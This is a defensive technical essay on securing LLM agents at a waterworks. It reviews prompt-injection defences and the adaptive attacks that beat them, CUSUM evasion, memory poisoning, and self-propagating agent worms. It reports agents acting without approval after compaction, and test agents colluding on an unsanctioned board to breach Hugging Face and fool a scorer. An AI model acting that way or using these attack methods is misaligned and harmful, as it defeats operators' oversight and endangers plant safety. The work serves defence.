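The researchers gave the attack each detector's confidence score, which outsiders seldom have. Even so, human attackers found 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Safeguards also lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts against Opus 4.6's graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

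MELON, a more sophisticated filter, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, instructions in the data probably caused them. Nasr and colleagues bypassed MELON 76% of the time. This rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could include an instruction to ignore the injected text if the agent was only summarising.

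Monitoring an agent's whole series of actions works better against attacks like ECLIPSE than filtering its input. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the attack succeeded 85.8% of the time against an input filter and 43.3% of the time against AgentDoG, which judges the agent's accumulated actions. The rate fell to 0.8% against a model trained with SecAlign, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training may also have stopped the model from completing long tasks.

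Marking untrusted text takes fewer resources than filtering it. In spotlighting, software puts delimiters around text so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted parts. In prompt sandwiching, it repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's actions as steps that had to come before the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

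*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of the same idea with invented customer data. The prompt contained a policy, labelled as trusted, that restricted the use of personal details, and a memo, labelled as untrusted, that claimed a form required them. Models put protected details in the form in 66.7% of sessions with the weakest policy wording and in 26.7% with the strictest. The two DeepSeek models obeyed the strictest policy every time, but three Claude models broke it in 8 of 18 sessions. A vendor's bulletin could similarly claim that every support request must include the plant's network diagram.

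Defenders reply that marking was always meant to be used with other protections. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector and with FIDES, a system that restricts where information can flow. At a plant, marking takes almost no effort to add and is worth having, but it shouldn't be the reason for giving an agent more access.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

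All of these defences depend on a model to judge text correctly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine set-ups under more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive AI attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only conventional code that checked each answer before delivery leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured code, because code can search an answer for a known secret but can't recognise bad maintenance advice.

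In plan-first designs such as CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request plans which tools to call and in what order, and conventional code carries out the plan. Text from documents and tools can fill in values, such as a part number, but it can't add a step. This is similar to a parameterised query because the structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

Suppose the operator asks the waterworks' agent to check last week's chlorine readings and, if they are low, open a work order for the pump. The plan then contains one query and at most one new order. An injected instruction to close all open orders has no effect, however persuasive, because the plan has no step that closes orders.

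The evidence for these designs is mostly this structural argument. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL or FIDES among the 12 defences they tested, and Kurakin and colleagues mention both without testing them. An adaptive attacker would look for what the plan doesn't constrain. False readings could still trigger an unnecessary work order, and text in a manual could still change the part number. The design also assumes that the request and the tool descriptions can be trusted, but ECLIPSE's attacker controls them.

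Information-flow control, the approach behind FIDES, addresses part of this problem. The software labels each value with its source and stops, say, a number in a supplier's manual from entering a setpoint proposal, or a network diagram from entering an e-mail. Dong and colleagues propose a similar check on every field of a tool call. Someone has to write these rules for each tool, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work.

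A fixed plan is also a poor fit for diagnosis. When the operator asks why chlorine is low, the agent can't know whether to inspect the pump, the analyser or the river until it has read some data. The agent could plan again after reading the data, but then untrusted text can influence the new plan. One compromise is to let the agent read freely while it has only read access, and have the operator approve a short fixed plan before the agent changes anything. The operator needs to see the proposed tool calls themselves, because an injected instruction could also have shaped the agent's explanation of them.

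## Drift in the model, the plant and the agent's behaviour

A test of an injection defence describes one model, with one prompt and one set of tools, on the day of the test. Drift can make that result invalid later. Engineers use the word for four different things:

- The plant's data change, so the agent receives readings or documents unlike those in its tests.
- The relation between the data and the correct action changes. The readings look familiar but now call for a different response.
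- Someone replaces the model, the prompt or a tool with a new version.
- The agent departs from its task during a long run, although nobody has replaced anything.

### Changes in the plant

Suppose engineers tested the water works' agent in summer. In winter the river is colder and carries more sediment, so the agent receives combinations of readings that no test case contained. Now suppose the utility switches to a supplier whose chlorine solution is weaker. Flow and temperature stay the same, but the pump has to run faster to deliver the same dose, so the old relation between readings and pump speed no longer holds. A monitor that compares incoming flow and temperature with past values would detect the colder river but not the weaker solution.

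The joint principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 describe drift in similar terms. A model may lose accuracy when it receives data that its training data did not represent, or when the production process changes. The agencies warn that drift can reduce productivity, safety and availability, but they give no measurements.

Most of the evidence concerns small predictive models. An LLM's weights usually stay fixed between updates, but an agent's memory can preserve an outdated relation. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which facts changed over time. After earlier facts reversed, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. An agent that remembers pump speeds for the old chlorine solution would face the same problem. How often LLM agents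 in working plants make this error is unknown.

### New versions, announced and unannounced

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and don't always announce updates. A controller with a 15-year service life could outlast ten such versions.

In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of software tasks, changing the model often broke the format of the output. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python. At the water works, such errors would probably stop the agent from opening work orders, which staff would notice quickly. But if a new version rated pump wear differently, staff might not notice for months.

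The same study also found a change without a new version. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent change at the provider. A single failure could also be chance, since LLM output is partly random. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a stronger case. Researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate an agent that adapts to its evaluator, and measured how closely the two were coupled. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers had checked that the procedure and the model's identifier were the same, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. A fault in the test software could also produce these zeros, so the case only suggests a silent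 update. Still, a fixed version name protects a utility less against such changes than a fixed model file on its own computers.

### Departures from the task over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had LLM agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The standing prompt set one goal, such as maximising profit, while the agents read news articles and e-mails in favour of another, such as cutting emissions. None of these texts contained a direct instruction to change the goal. On a drift scale from 0 (none) to 1, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably but did not eliminate it.

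Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test over 30 steps, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all such tests. If a utility replaces its model partway through a long job and keeps the history, the new model may continue the old one's mistake. Tests that start without that history would not reveal this.

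Menon and colleagues also rewrote the standing prompt halfway through a run to reverse the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Restarting an agent with an empty history is therefore safer after an emergency change to its prompt. The effect of an inherited history differed greatly between the trading simulation and a simulated emergency room, so its size in a plant is hard to predict.

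An agent can also lose its instructions altogether. When the record of a long job becomes too long for the model to take in, software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest e-mails to delete but not to act until told. The agent obeyed until compaction, then deleted ten e-mails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average in tests with the first paper's benchmark.

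Compaction seems especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. At the water works, an operator might tell the agent to propose no new doses while a technician calibrates the chlorine analyser. After compaction, the agent could still be working on the chlorine problem but no longer have that instruction.

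Extracting constraints and storing them separately from the summary preserved most of them. It is even better to have conventional software enforce rules that protect the plant, for example by blocking dose proposals during calibration.

These tests cover office, trading and coding agents, and there is little evidence from longer use. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift, but this figure is projected from simulated workflows rather than measured in deployed agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

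### Whether drift is a threat or a reliability fault

The objection to listing drift as a threat is that a threat needs an adversary. Drift can come from a cold river or a worn pump, which nobody intends, and plants already manage such changes through maintenance and quality control. Treating every ageing part as a security matter would also make the threat model longer and could lead to the wrong response, such as isolating a system that only needs recalibration. CISA and its partners partly support this view, since their table of AI risks lists model drift separately from cybersecurity risks. *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (2025) names "decision drift" as a vulnerability of industrial agents, but it simulates other kinds of attack, such as false data injection and denial of service.

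One argument for including drift in a threat model is that it invalidates security tests. If an agent resisted 98% of injections in March and the provider changed the model in June, the utility no longer knows how well its agent resists them. That makes drift relevant to security but not a threat in itself, and the same could be said of staff turnover.

Drift can also hide an attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) considers a greenhouse whose anomaly detector regularly retrains on recent data because plants grow and the seasons change. An attacker could add small, slowly growing anomalies to those data until the detector accepts clearly abnormal humidity as normal. The paper does not test this attack, but experiments support the mechanism. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control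 Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) used synthetic and real-world industrial data to show that faking sensor signals while neural-network detectors retrain can make them miss later attacks.

The strongest argument for including drift in a threat model is that an attacker can cause it deliberately. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an adversary can bias the summary produced by compaction so that it omits a legitimate safety rule. An attacker can also falsify a plant's sensor data, which *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows can lead engineers to design an unstable controller while the anomaly score stays the same. This attack requires knowledge of the system's true model, which few outsiders would have. The paper concerns conventional controllers, but an agent that tunes a process from historical readings would depend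 on the same data.

It makes sense to keep all drift in the threat model, rather than class deliberate drift as data poisoning and leave the rest to maintenance, and to record the cause as unknown until someone has established it. Staff see the symptom before they know the cause. When the agent's proposed doses start to fall, the reason could be the season, a model update or a falsified sensor. NIST's threat sources also include some that don't involve an adversary. CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds to detect drift, harmful model changes and security risks alike, although they use separate headings for these problems.

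### Detecting small, lasting changes with CUSUM

An alarm that looks at each value separately misses small changes. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest observation, standardised by subtracting the normal average and dividing by the normal standard deviation. S starts at 0 and never falls below it. Each update subtracts an allowance k so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

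Suppose the agent proposes one dose a day, averaging 1.60 mg/L with a standard deviation of 0.10 mg/L (invented figures). The utility is worried about under-dosing, so it counts deviations below the average as positive. With k = 0.5, a proposal of 1.50 mg/L gives x = 1 and raises S by 0.5. A proposal of 1.60 mg/L gives x = 0 and lowers S by 0.5, unless S is already near 0.

If the average falls by one standard deviation for good, S rises by 0.5 a day on average and takes about ten days to reach h = 5. If it falls by only 0.4 standard deviations, the average daily step is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. S then tends to return to 0, and only a chance run of low doses sets off the alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of observations until an alarm:

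(e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²), where a = k − shift and b = h + 1.166

For a shift of 0.4, a is 0.1 and b is 6.166, which gives about 60 observations. The other values below come from *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the statistics software SAS. The last column shows a more sensitive setting.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average observations until alarm, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Average observations until alarm, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
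|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 931 | 737 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.4 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |

According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an alarm that reacts only to single values more than three standard deviations from normal takes an average of 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

Collecting data more often doesn't always speed up detection. The table assumes independent observations, but chlorine readings a minute apart are usually similar. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 observations raised one every 38 when successive values had a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

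### What a patient attacker can gain

An attacker who knows k and h can calculate how much manipulation the rule allows. Since S rises by at least x − k each time, S after n observations is at least the sum of all the x values minus nk. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to keep S at or below h, so

average of x ≤ k + h/n

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average over 100 days can be as high as 0.55. At the water works, an attacker with full control over the proposed doses could therefore keep them 0.055 mg/L below normal for 100 days, and almost as far below indefinitely. Halving k roughly halves the long-run shortfall.

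Most attackers would have less control, because they could falsify some of the agent's data but not remove the natural variation in its proposals. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that such an attacker can control the sum only on average, and describes attacks that pause and resume to avoid an alarm. An owner who tolerates very few false alarms has to set a high h, which lets the attacker push the sum higher without raising an alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes a subtler attack that raises alarms exactly as often as the detector normally raises false ones. Operators who are used to dismissing one alarm a month would see nothing unusual. Both papers analyse detectors mathematically, and the second assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system.

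A reduction of 0.055 mg/L probably matters little by itself. A moving baseline is a greater danger. If the utility recalculates the normal average every month from the latest data, and the average falls by 0.04 mg/L (0.4 standard deviations) each time, the baseline falls by 0.48 mg/L in a year. The agent would then be proposing 1.12 mg/L instead of 1.60 mg/L, a cut of 30%, even though no month differed much from the one before.

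Keeping the original baseline alongside the current one would expose this. After three months the proposals would be 1.2 standard deviations below the original average, a shift that CUSUM normally detects within about ten observations. But a fixed baseline also raises an alarm every winter. The utility could compare each month with the same month in earlier years, or predict the dose from flow and temperature and monitor the difference. The flow and temperature sensors need separate protection, or the attacker can falsify the prediction as well as the dose.

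### Reference tests and retesting

A fixed reference test is a set of cases with known correct answers that engineers run at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends including "canary" cases that reveal changes in a model's characteristic behaviour. The test is the best defence against silent updates because the cases stay the same, so any lasting difference in the results must come from the agent. But fixed cases also prevent the test from detecting a change in the plant. If the chlorine solution is weaker, an agent can still pass every old case by recommending pump speeds that are now wrong.

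*RADE* (2026) therefore proposes testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. It also defines a simple measure of drift between versions:

D = the probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same request

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If 12 of 200 cases change, the estimate of D is 6%, and engineers know which 12 to inspect. Some changes may be improvements and others may be chance, so it helps to run the old version twice and see how often its outcomes differ. D has a serious limitation for a plant because it ignores numerical values. If the old version proposes 1.5 mg/L and the new one 2.5 mg/L, the case counts as unchanged because both responses propose a dose. Engineers also need to score the values.

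A plant should rerun its full test set after every change to the model, prompt, tools or document index. Retesting only the cases most likely to get worse would save time, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no generally reliable way to predict them on coding tasks. One warning sign that was fairly informative for one update of the Qwen models was much weaker for the next. If the agent calls a model at several points, such as to reword a query and then to answer it, each step needs its own test.

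*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for new model versions: suspend the agent, discard its behavioural baseline, build a new one, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation. Keeping the old baseline could produce false alarms or, worse, false confidence. But the rule works only if the utility knows the version has changed, so it still needs regular reference tests. It also needs to be able to run the plant while the agent is suspended.

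CISA and its partners recommend continually updating AI models with new plant data to reduce errors, but Kravchik and colleagues' attack used this kind of retraining. An engineer should therefore review new data before it changes a model or baseline, and check at least some of it against an independent measurement.

### Rollback and manual operation

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. CISA and its partners advise owners to define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. Rollback works well for prompts, tool settings and document indexes if the utility has kept copies. It works for a hosted model only until the provider retires the old version. A utility can keep an open model on its own computers indefinitely, but the open models in recent injection tests resisted attacks poorly. An old version also keeps its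 security flaws.

Rolling back the software can't undo a change in the plant. If the pump wears out or the chlorine solution changes, last year's agent will be at least as wrong as this year's. Staff therefore need to find out what has changed before they restore anything. If they suspect an attack, they should first save the current memory, prompt and logs, because restoring a backup may overwrite the evidence.

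When staff don't know the cause, they can stop using the agent. The joint principles call for thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and for mechanisms to make the switch. A fallback that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed. Operators at the water works could therefore run one shift a month without the agent, choosing the dose from laboratory results and the written procedure.

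Switching the agent off does not by itself restore a safe dose, because the PLC keeps following the last setpoint an operator approved, and that setpoint may reflect months of drift. The utility needs a fallback dose calculated by engineers independently of the agent, and operators should check it against a fresh water sample before relying on it.

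## Attacks on coordination between agents

Suppose the water works replaces its single agent with four. A document agent searches the manuals, a condition agent interprets the sensor history, and a maintenance agent decides which repairs the pumps need. A scheduling agent books crews and pump outages without asking for approval. Each agent needs fewer tools and less access than the single agent did, which is a security advantage. But the scheduling agent never reads the manuals or the sensor data. It relies on reports from the other three agents, and a coordination attack exploits that reliance.

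Agents can exchange such reports through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed so that agents from different makers could delegate tasks to one another.

### How attackers exploit the links between agents

Impersonation means sending messages under another agent's identity. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a survey with no tests of its own, describes an attacker who poses as a coordinator and issues commands. An intruder posing as the maintenance agent could tell the scheduling agent to cancel a pump inspection. In a variant called a Sybil attack, the attacker registers many fake agents to outvote the genuine ones.

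An attacker can also falsify a message from a genuine sender. *The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, points out that a message may pass through several agents, each of which can add, remove or reword something. An instruction can also be spread over several harmless-looking messages that make sense only together.

An agent with less access can abuse delegated authority by getting an agent with more access to act for it, which makes the second agent a "confused deputy". For example, the document agent can't book an outage, but it can report that the manufacturer wants pump 2 stopped at once, and the scheduling agent may then book one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) explains that the agent making the final call often lacks the context in which another agent prepared the request. A human approver can have the same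 problem if the screen shows the first agent's stated aim but not the tool calls that other agents will make. These examples come from a catalogue of 193 threats, drafted with an AI model and reviewed by an expert, so they are plausible cases, not test results.

If the agents share a memory, a false entry can reach all four without any message being sent. A false note that a technician replaced pump 2's diaphragm in May would lead the maintenance agent to postpone the next replacement. When the scheduling agent checks that decision, it finds the same note, which looks like confirmation.

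The remaining mechanisms are collusion, in which several compromised agents support one another's false reports, and self-propagation, in which a text causes each agent that reads it to pass it on.

### Cascading errors and unrequested coordination

An accidental cascading failure can look the same in the logs as an attack. If the document agent misreads the diaphragm's service life, the maintenance agent may postpone the replacement and the scheduling agent may send the crew elsewhere. To tell an error from an attack, an investigator has to trace the false value to its first appearance and find out who could have put it there. In either case, the immediate response is to stop the agents from acting on the value. After that, an error calls for a better check, while an attacker may come back by another route.

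Agents can also start coordinating without being asked. The main documented case, from July 2026, did not involve an industrial system. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the agents ran their own code on its servers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to fool the test's automated scorer.

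This incident does not show how often agents in a plant would do such a thing, because these agents had been given hacking tasks. They found one another by noticing traces of other agents in a shared software repository that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. Likewise, if the water works cut every message link between its agents, they would still have a channel in the work-order system, which all four can read and some can write to. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI plans to restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better and monitor the models' written reasoning more closely.

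### Two compromised agents in a system of checks

Dividing checks between agents should make attacks harder, because an attacker who deceives one agent still has to get past the others. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three simulated organisations: a bank's customer service, a software company and a sales department. In each, a lead agent split up a request, coordinators distributed the parts, and specialists checked them or carried them out. The agents communicated through A2A, and each specialist had only the tools for its role. None of the three organisations resembles a plant as closely as NRT-Bench, which simulates a five-role operator team.

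The attacker could compromise two agents, but not the one that would carry out the harmful action. The attacker also knew every agent's role and could read the messages between them, which few outsiders could do at a plant.

1. The researchers replace the outputs of various sets of agents with false but harmless-looking ones, and measure how often an attack succeeds with each set.
2. They calculate how much each agent contributes to the attack's success, and how much more each pair achieves together than separately.
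3. For a new task, software picks the most promising pair, based on results from similar tasks.
4. An AI model writes the manipulations for both agents at once, so that their false reports agree.
5. If the attack fails, a judge identifies what blocked it, and the model revises the manipulations.

The measure in the second step is the Shapley value from game theory. If v(C) is the attack success rate when the attacker controls the set of agents C, then

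Shapley value of agent i = average of [v(C with i added) − v(C)]

The average covers every order in which the attacker could compromise the agents, and C is the set of agents compromised before i. In an invented example, an attack on the water works has a 10% chance of success if only the document agent is compromised, 10% if only the condition agent is, 60% if both are and 0% if neither is. The document agent adds 10 percentage points if it is compromised first and 50 if it is compromised second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The condition agent's is also 30. Compromising both adds 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so this would be a good pair to attack.

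Xu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones, using two compromised agents each time.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASTRIKE | 61.8% | 55.6% | 51.0% |
| AutoTransform: a model rewrites agents' role descriptions | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.4% |
| TAMAS: hand-written additions to prompts | 0% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| GCA: prompts for collusion from a template | 0% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
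| AiTM: a model reflects on its attacks and improves them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers developed the MASTRIKE and AiTM attacks against Opus 4.7, then reused them on the other two models. The first column therefore gives results for an attacker who can practise on the target, and the other two show that much of the effect carries over to models the attacker has never tried. TAMAS, GCA and AutoTransform were not developed against the target, which may explain part of MASTRIKE's lead over them.

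Against Opus 4.7, the attack succeeded in 60% to 95% of cases in the bank, depending on the type of harm, and in 25% to 35% in the sales department. Some attacks on the sales department may have failed because its agents couldn't finish the job, rather than because of better security. With the same model, the department completed none of its legitimate tasks for handling deals and only 5% of those for payments.

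In one bank case, the attacker asked for a new password on a customer's account from an unfamiliar device. The compromised identity agent accepted false evidence, and the compromised device agent marked the device as trusted. A third, uncompromised agent correctly reported suspicious activity, but the system reset the password anyway. Similarly, at the water works, the document and condition agents could report that pump 2 can run until autumn, and the scheduling agent could postpone the inspection even though a technician has reported a leak. To prevent this, conventional software could block any postponement until a person has dealt with all open warnings. This would delay some harmless changes, but a majority of agents could no longer override a correct warning.

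Ordinary code could easily have caught some of the harmful actions. For example, the agents in the sales department refunded $192,000 to a customer who had paid $153,600, and a check comparing the two amounts would have detected this.

Only a few agents had much influence on whether an attack succeeded, and these differed by task. A utility should therefore identify which agents matter for each harmful outcome. The condition agent probably matters most for a missed repair, and the scheduling agent for two pumps being out of service at once.

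Monitoring the whole exchange does not fully solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues tested several safety filters from the software company Salesforce on three attack scenarios set in a sales department. Some filters were twice as accurate for some combinations of compromised agents as for others. The harm often came from a series of decisions that each looked plausible.

### Text that agents pass on

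*SoK* introduces the term "Viral Agent Loop" for a cycle where one agent reads a malicious text and uses its ordinary tools to copy it into something it writes. A second agent that retrieves the text can then spread it in the same way. The attack doesn't require a software flaw. At the water works, a work order could contain an instruction telling the maintenance agent to copy that instruction into every new order. The scheduling agent reads all the orders, so it would receive the instruction too.

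*SoK* tested none of this itself. Its main evidence is Morris II, an experiment in which a prompt made an AI e-mail assistant leak data and forward the prompt to other assistants. The review also infers, from what agents with write access can do, that malicious text could keep circulating through shared wikis and code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that Morris II and a similar experiment, Prompt Infection, relied on hand-made attacks in specific applications, and that neither attack survived from one session to the next.

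Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, have since tested an attack that survives from one session to the next, using the general-purpose agent OpenClaw on an isolated network. A message persuades an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The agent then passes the instructions on to others in shared chats. This worked in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and in 82% of the trials in which the instructions came in a skill package. The attack spread up to five steps from agent to agent, weakening mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public deployments the researchers examined had switched on the controls that would stop the attack.

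Agents can also spread ideas by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and prompted one to win the others over to a cause. The causes ranged from protecting whales to AI supremacy. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the prompted agent could reach the group only through one other agent, the causes seldom spread beyond that intermediary.

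A short warning in the standing prompt made agents almost immune to the attack, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. A utility should add such a warning, which takes a minute to write, but not depend on it, because adaptive attackers have overcome most defences that rely on wording to stop prompt injection.

The message also tends to change as agents put it in their own words. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. A text about American dominance gradually turned into a note about the Linux computers the agents ran on. These changes make it harder to spread a specific false claim about pump 2, but texts that included an instruction to copy them word for word often survived better.

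Whether a text spreads widely depends on how many other agents each carrier contacts. If a carrier contacts n agents and each contact succeeds with probability p, it creates np new carriers on average. The text spreads through a large network only if

np > 1

If each contact passes the text on with probability p = 0.2, an epidemic requires each carrier to contact more than five other agents. A water works with four agents is too small for this, but an epidemic could spread among a vendor's agents if they serve 200 utilities and share a message channel. At the water works, the attack needs only one step, from the maintenance agent to the scheduling agent.

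### When a majority vote helps

A utility could try to protect itself by asking several agents the same question and following the majority. Suppose five agents each decide whether pump 2 can safely run until the next planned outage, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three agents are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

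The first term covers the ten ways exactly three agents can be wrong, the second covers the five ways exactly four can be wrong, and the third covers the case where all five are wrong. They add up to about 0.86%, far below the 10% for a single agent.

If all five agents take the diaphragm's service life from the same page of the manual, and a poisoned page makes them wrong 10% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The vote doesn't reduce the error rate, and a unanimous result may make the operator less likely to question it. The risk can be far higher than 10% for a question the attacker has chosen, because the attacker can alter the page that answers it.

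| Who votes | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10% |
| Five agents with independent errors | 0.86% |
| Five agents that rely on the same poisoned source | 10% |
| Five agents, two of them compromised and always wrong | 27.1% |

In the last row, the majority is wrong if any of the three honest agents makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − 0.9³. The utility would do better to ask one honest agent, if it knew which ones were honest.

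When agents vote on a decision, separate data sources matter more than the number of agents. To judge whether a pump is worn, one agent could use the vibration sensor, another the running hours recorded by the PLC, and a third a technician's inspection report. If two of them report wear and an agent relying on the manual disagrees, someone should inspect the pump. Using different models gives only limited protection, because prompt injections that work on one model often work on others. The utility also needs a fixed list of agents that may vote, because otherwise an attacker could add fake agents to the vote (a Sybil attack).

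### What authentication can't do

The sending agent's software authenticates a message by signing it, as a vendor signs a file. This prevents an intruder without the secret key from posing as the maintenance agent, and it reveals any change made to the message in transit. The signature should also cover the time and the intended recipient. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine message that pump 2 is in good condition and resend it six months later.

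Authentication doesn't help when someone has deceived a genuine agent. Suppose a prompt injection in a work order leads the maintenance agent to ask the scheduling agent to cancel an inspection. The maintenance agent's software signs the request, and the scheduling agent's software correctly finds the signature valid, because the maintenance agent did send the request and nobody has changed it since.

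Piccardo and colleagues similarly point out that A2A checks who is making a request but not why, so a compromised agent can use its own valid credentials to get other agents to do harm. They illustrate this with an invented case of financial fraud but did not test the attack. Xu and colleagues' results support the point, though, because the compromised agents in their simulations were genuine members of the system.

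Piccardo and colleagues propose checking whether each request fits the sender's role and purpose. If another AI model does the checking, it has to read the same contaminated text, as *SoK* points out, and the attacker may deceive it too. For scheduling, conventional code can do much of the checking, such as confirming that the maintenance agent has named an existing fault and that enough pumps remain in service.

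| Attack | Effect of authentication | What else the water works could do |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Stops it, unless the attacker has the key | Keep a fixed list of agents |
| Falsified message | Reveals changes on the way, but not a false summary by a relaying agent | Forward the original message with the summary |
| Abuse of delegated authority | None if the sender is genuine | Limit each request to one task |
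| Corrupted shared memory | Shows which agent wrote an entry | Restrict who can write; check entries against records |
| Collusion | None | Require an independent measurement |
| Self-propagating text | None | Allow only fixed fields in messages |

Narrow delegation limits what a deceived agent can request. When an operator asks for a repair plan for pump 2, the software can issue a permission that covers only that pump for that week and that no agent can extend or pass on. The scheduling agent's software then refuses a request to stop pump 3, even if the maintenance agent signed it. Wang and colleagues warn that fixed permissions become outdated when agents keep changing roles. This is less of a problem for a waterworks, where the same few agents do the same jobs for years.

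Narrow delegation can't stop an agent from doing harm with the permissions its job requires. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' simulations had only the tools for their roles, but one specialist's role included resetting passwords. Similarly, the scheduling agent has to be able to move inspections. The utility can at least set limits in conventional code, such as blocking any agent from postponing an inspection beyond the date an engineer has set or taking a pump out of service when only two are running.

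To limit the spread of malicious text, the utility can replace free text between agents with fixed fields, such as pump number, type of job, earliest date and latest date. A date field can't hold an instruction to copy the text to other agents. Shared memory and work orders need the same restriction, or the text will spread through them instead. Fixed fields don't stop false information, because a false date still fits. They also remove details that fit no field, such as a technician's remark that the pump smells of burning. The software can send such remarks to a person instead of another agent.

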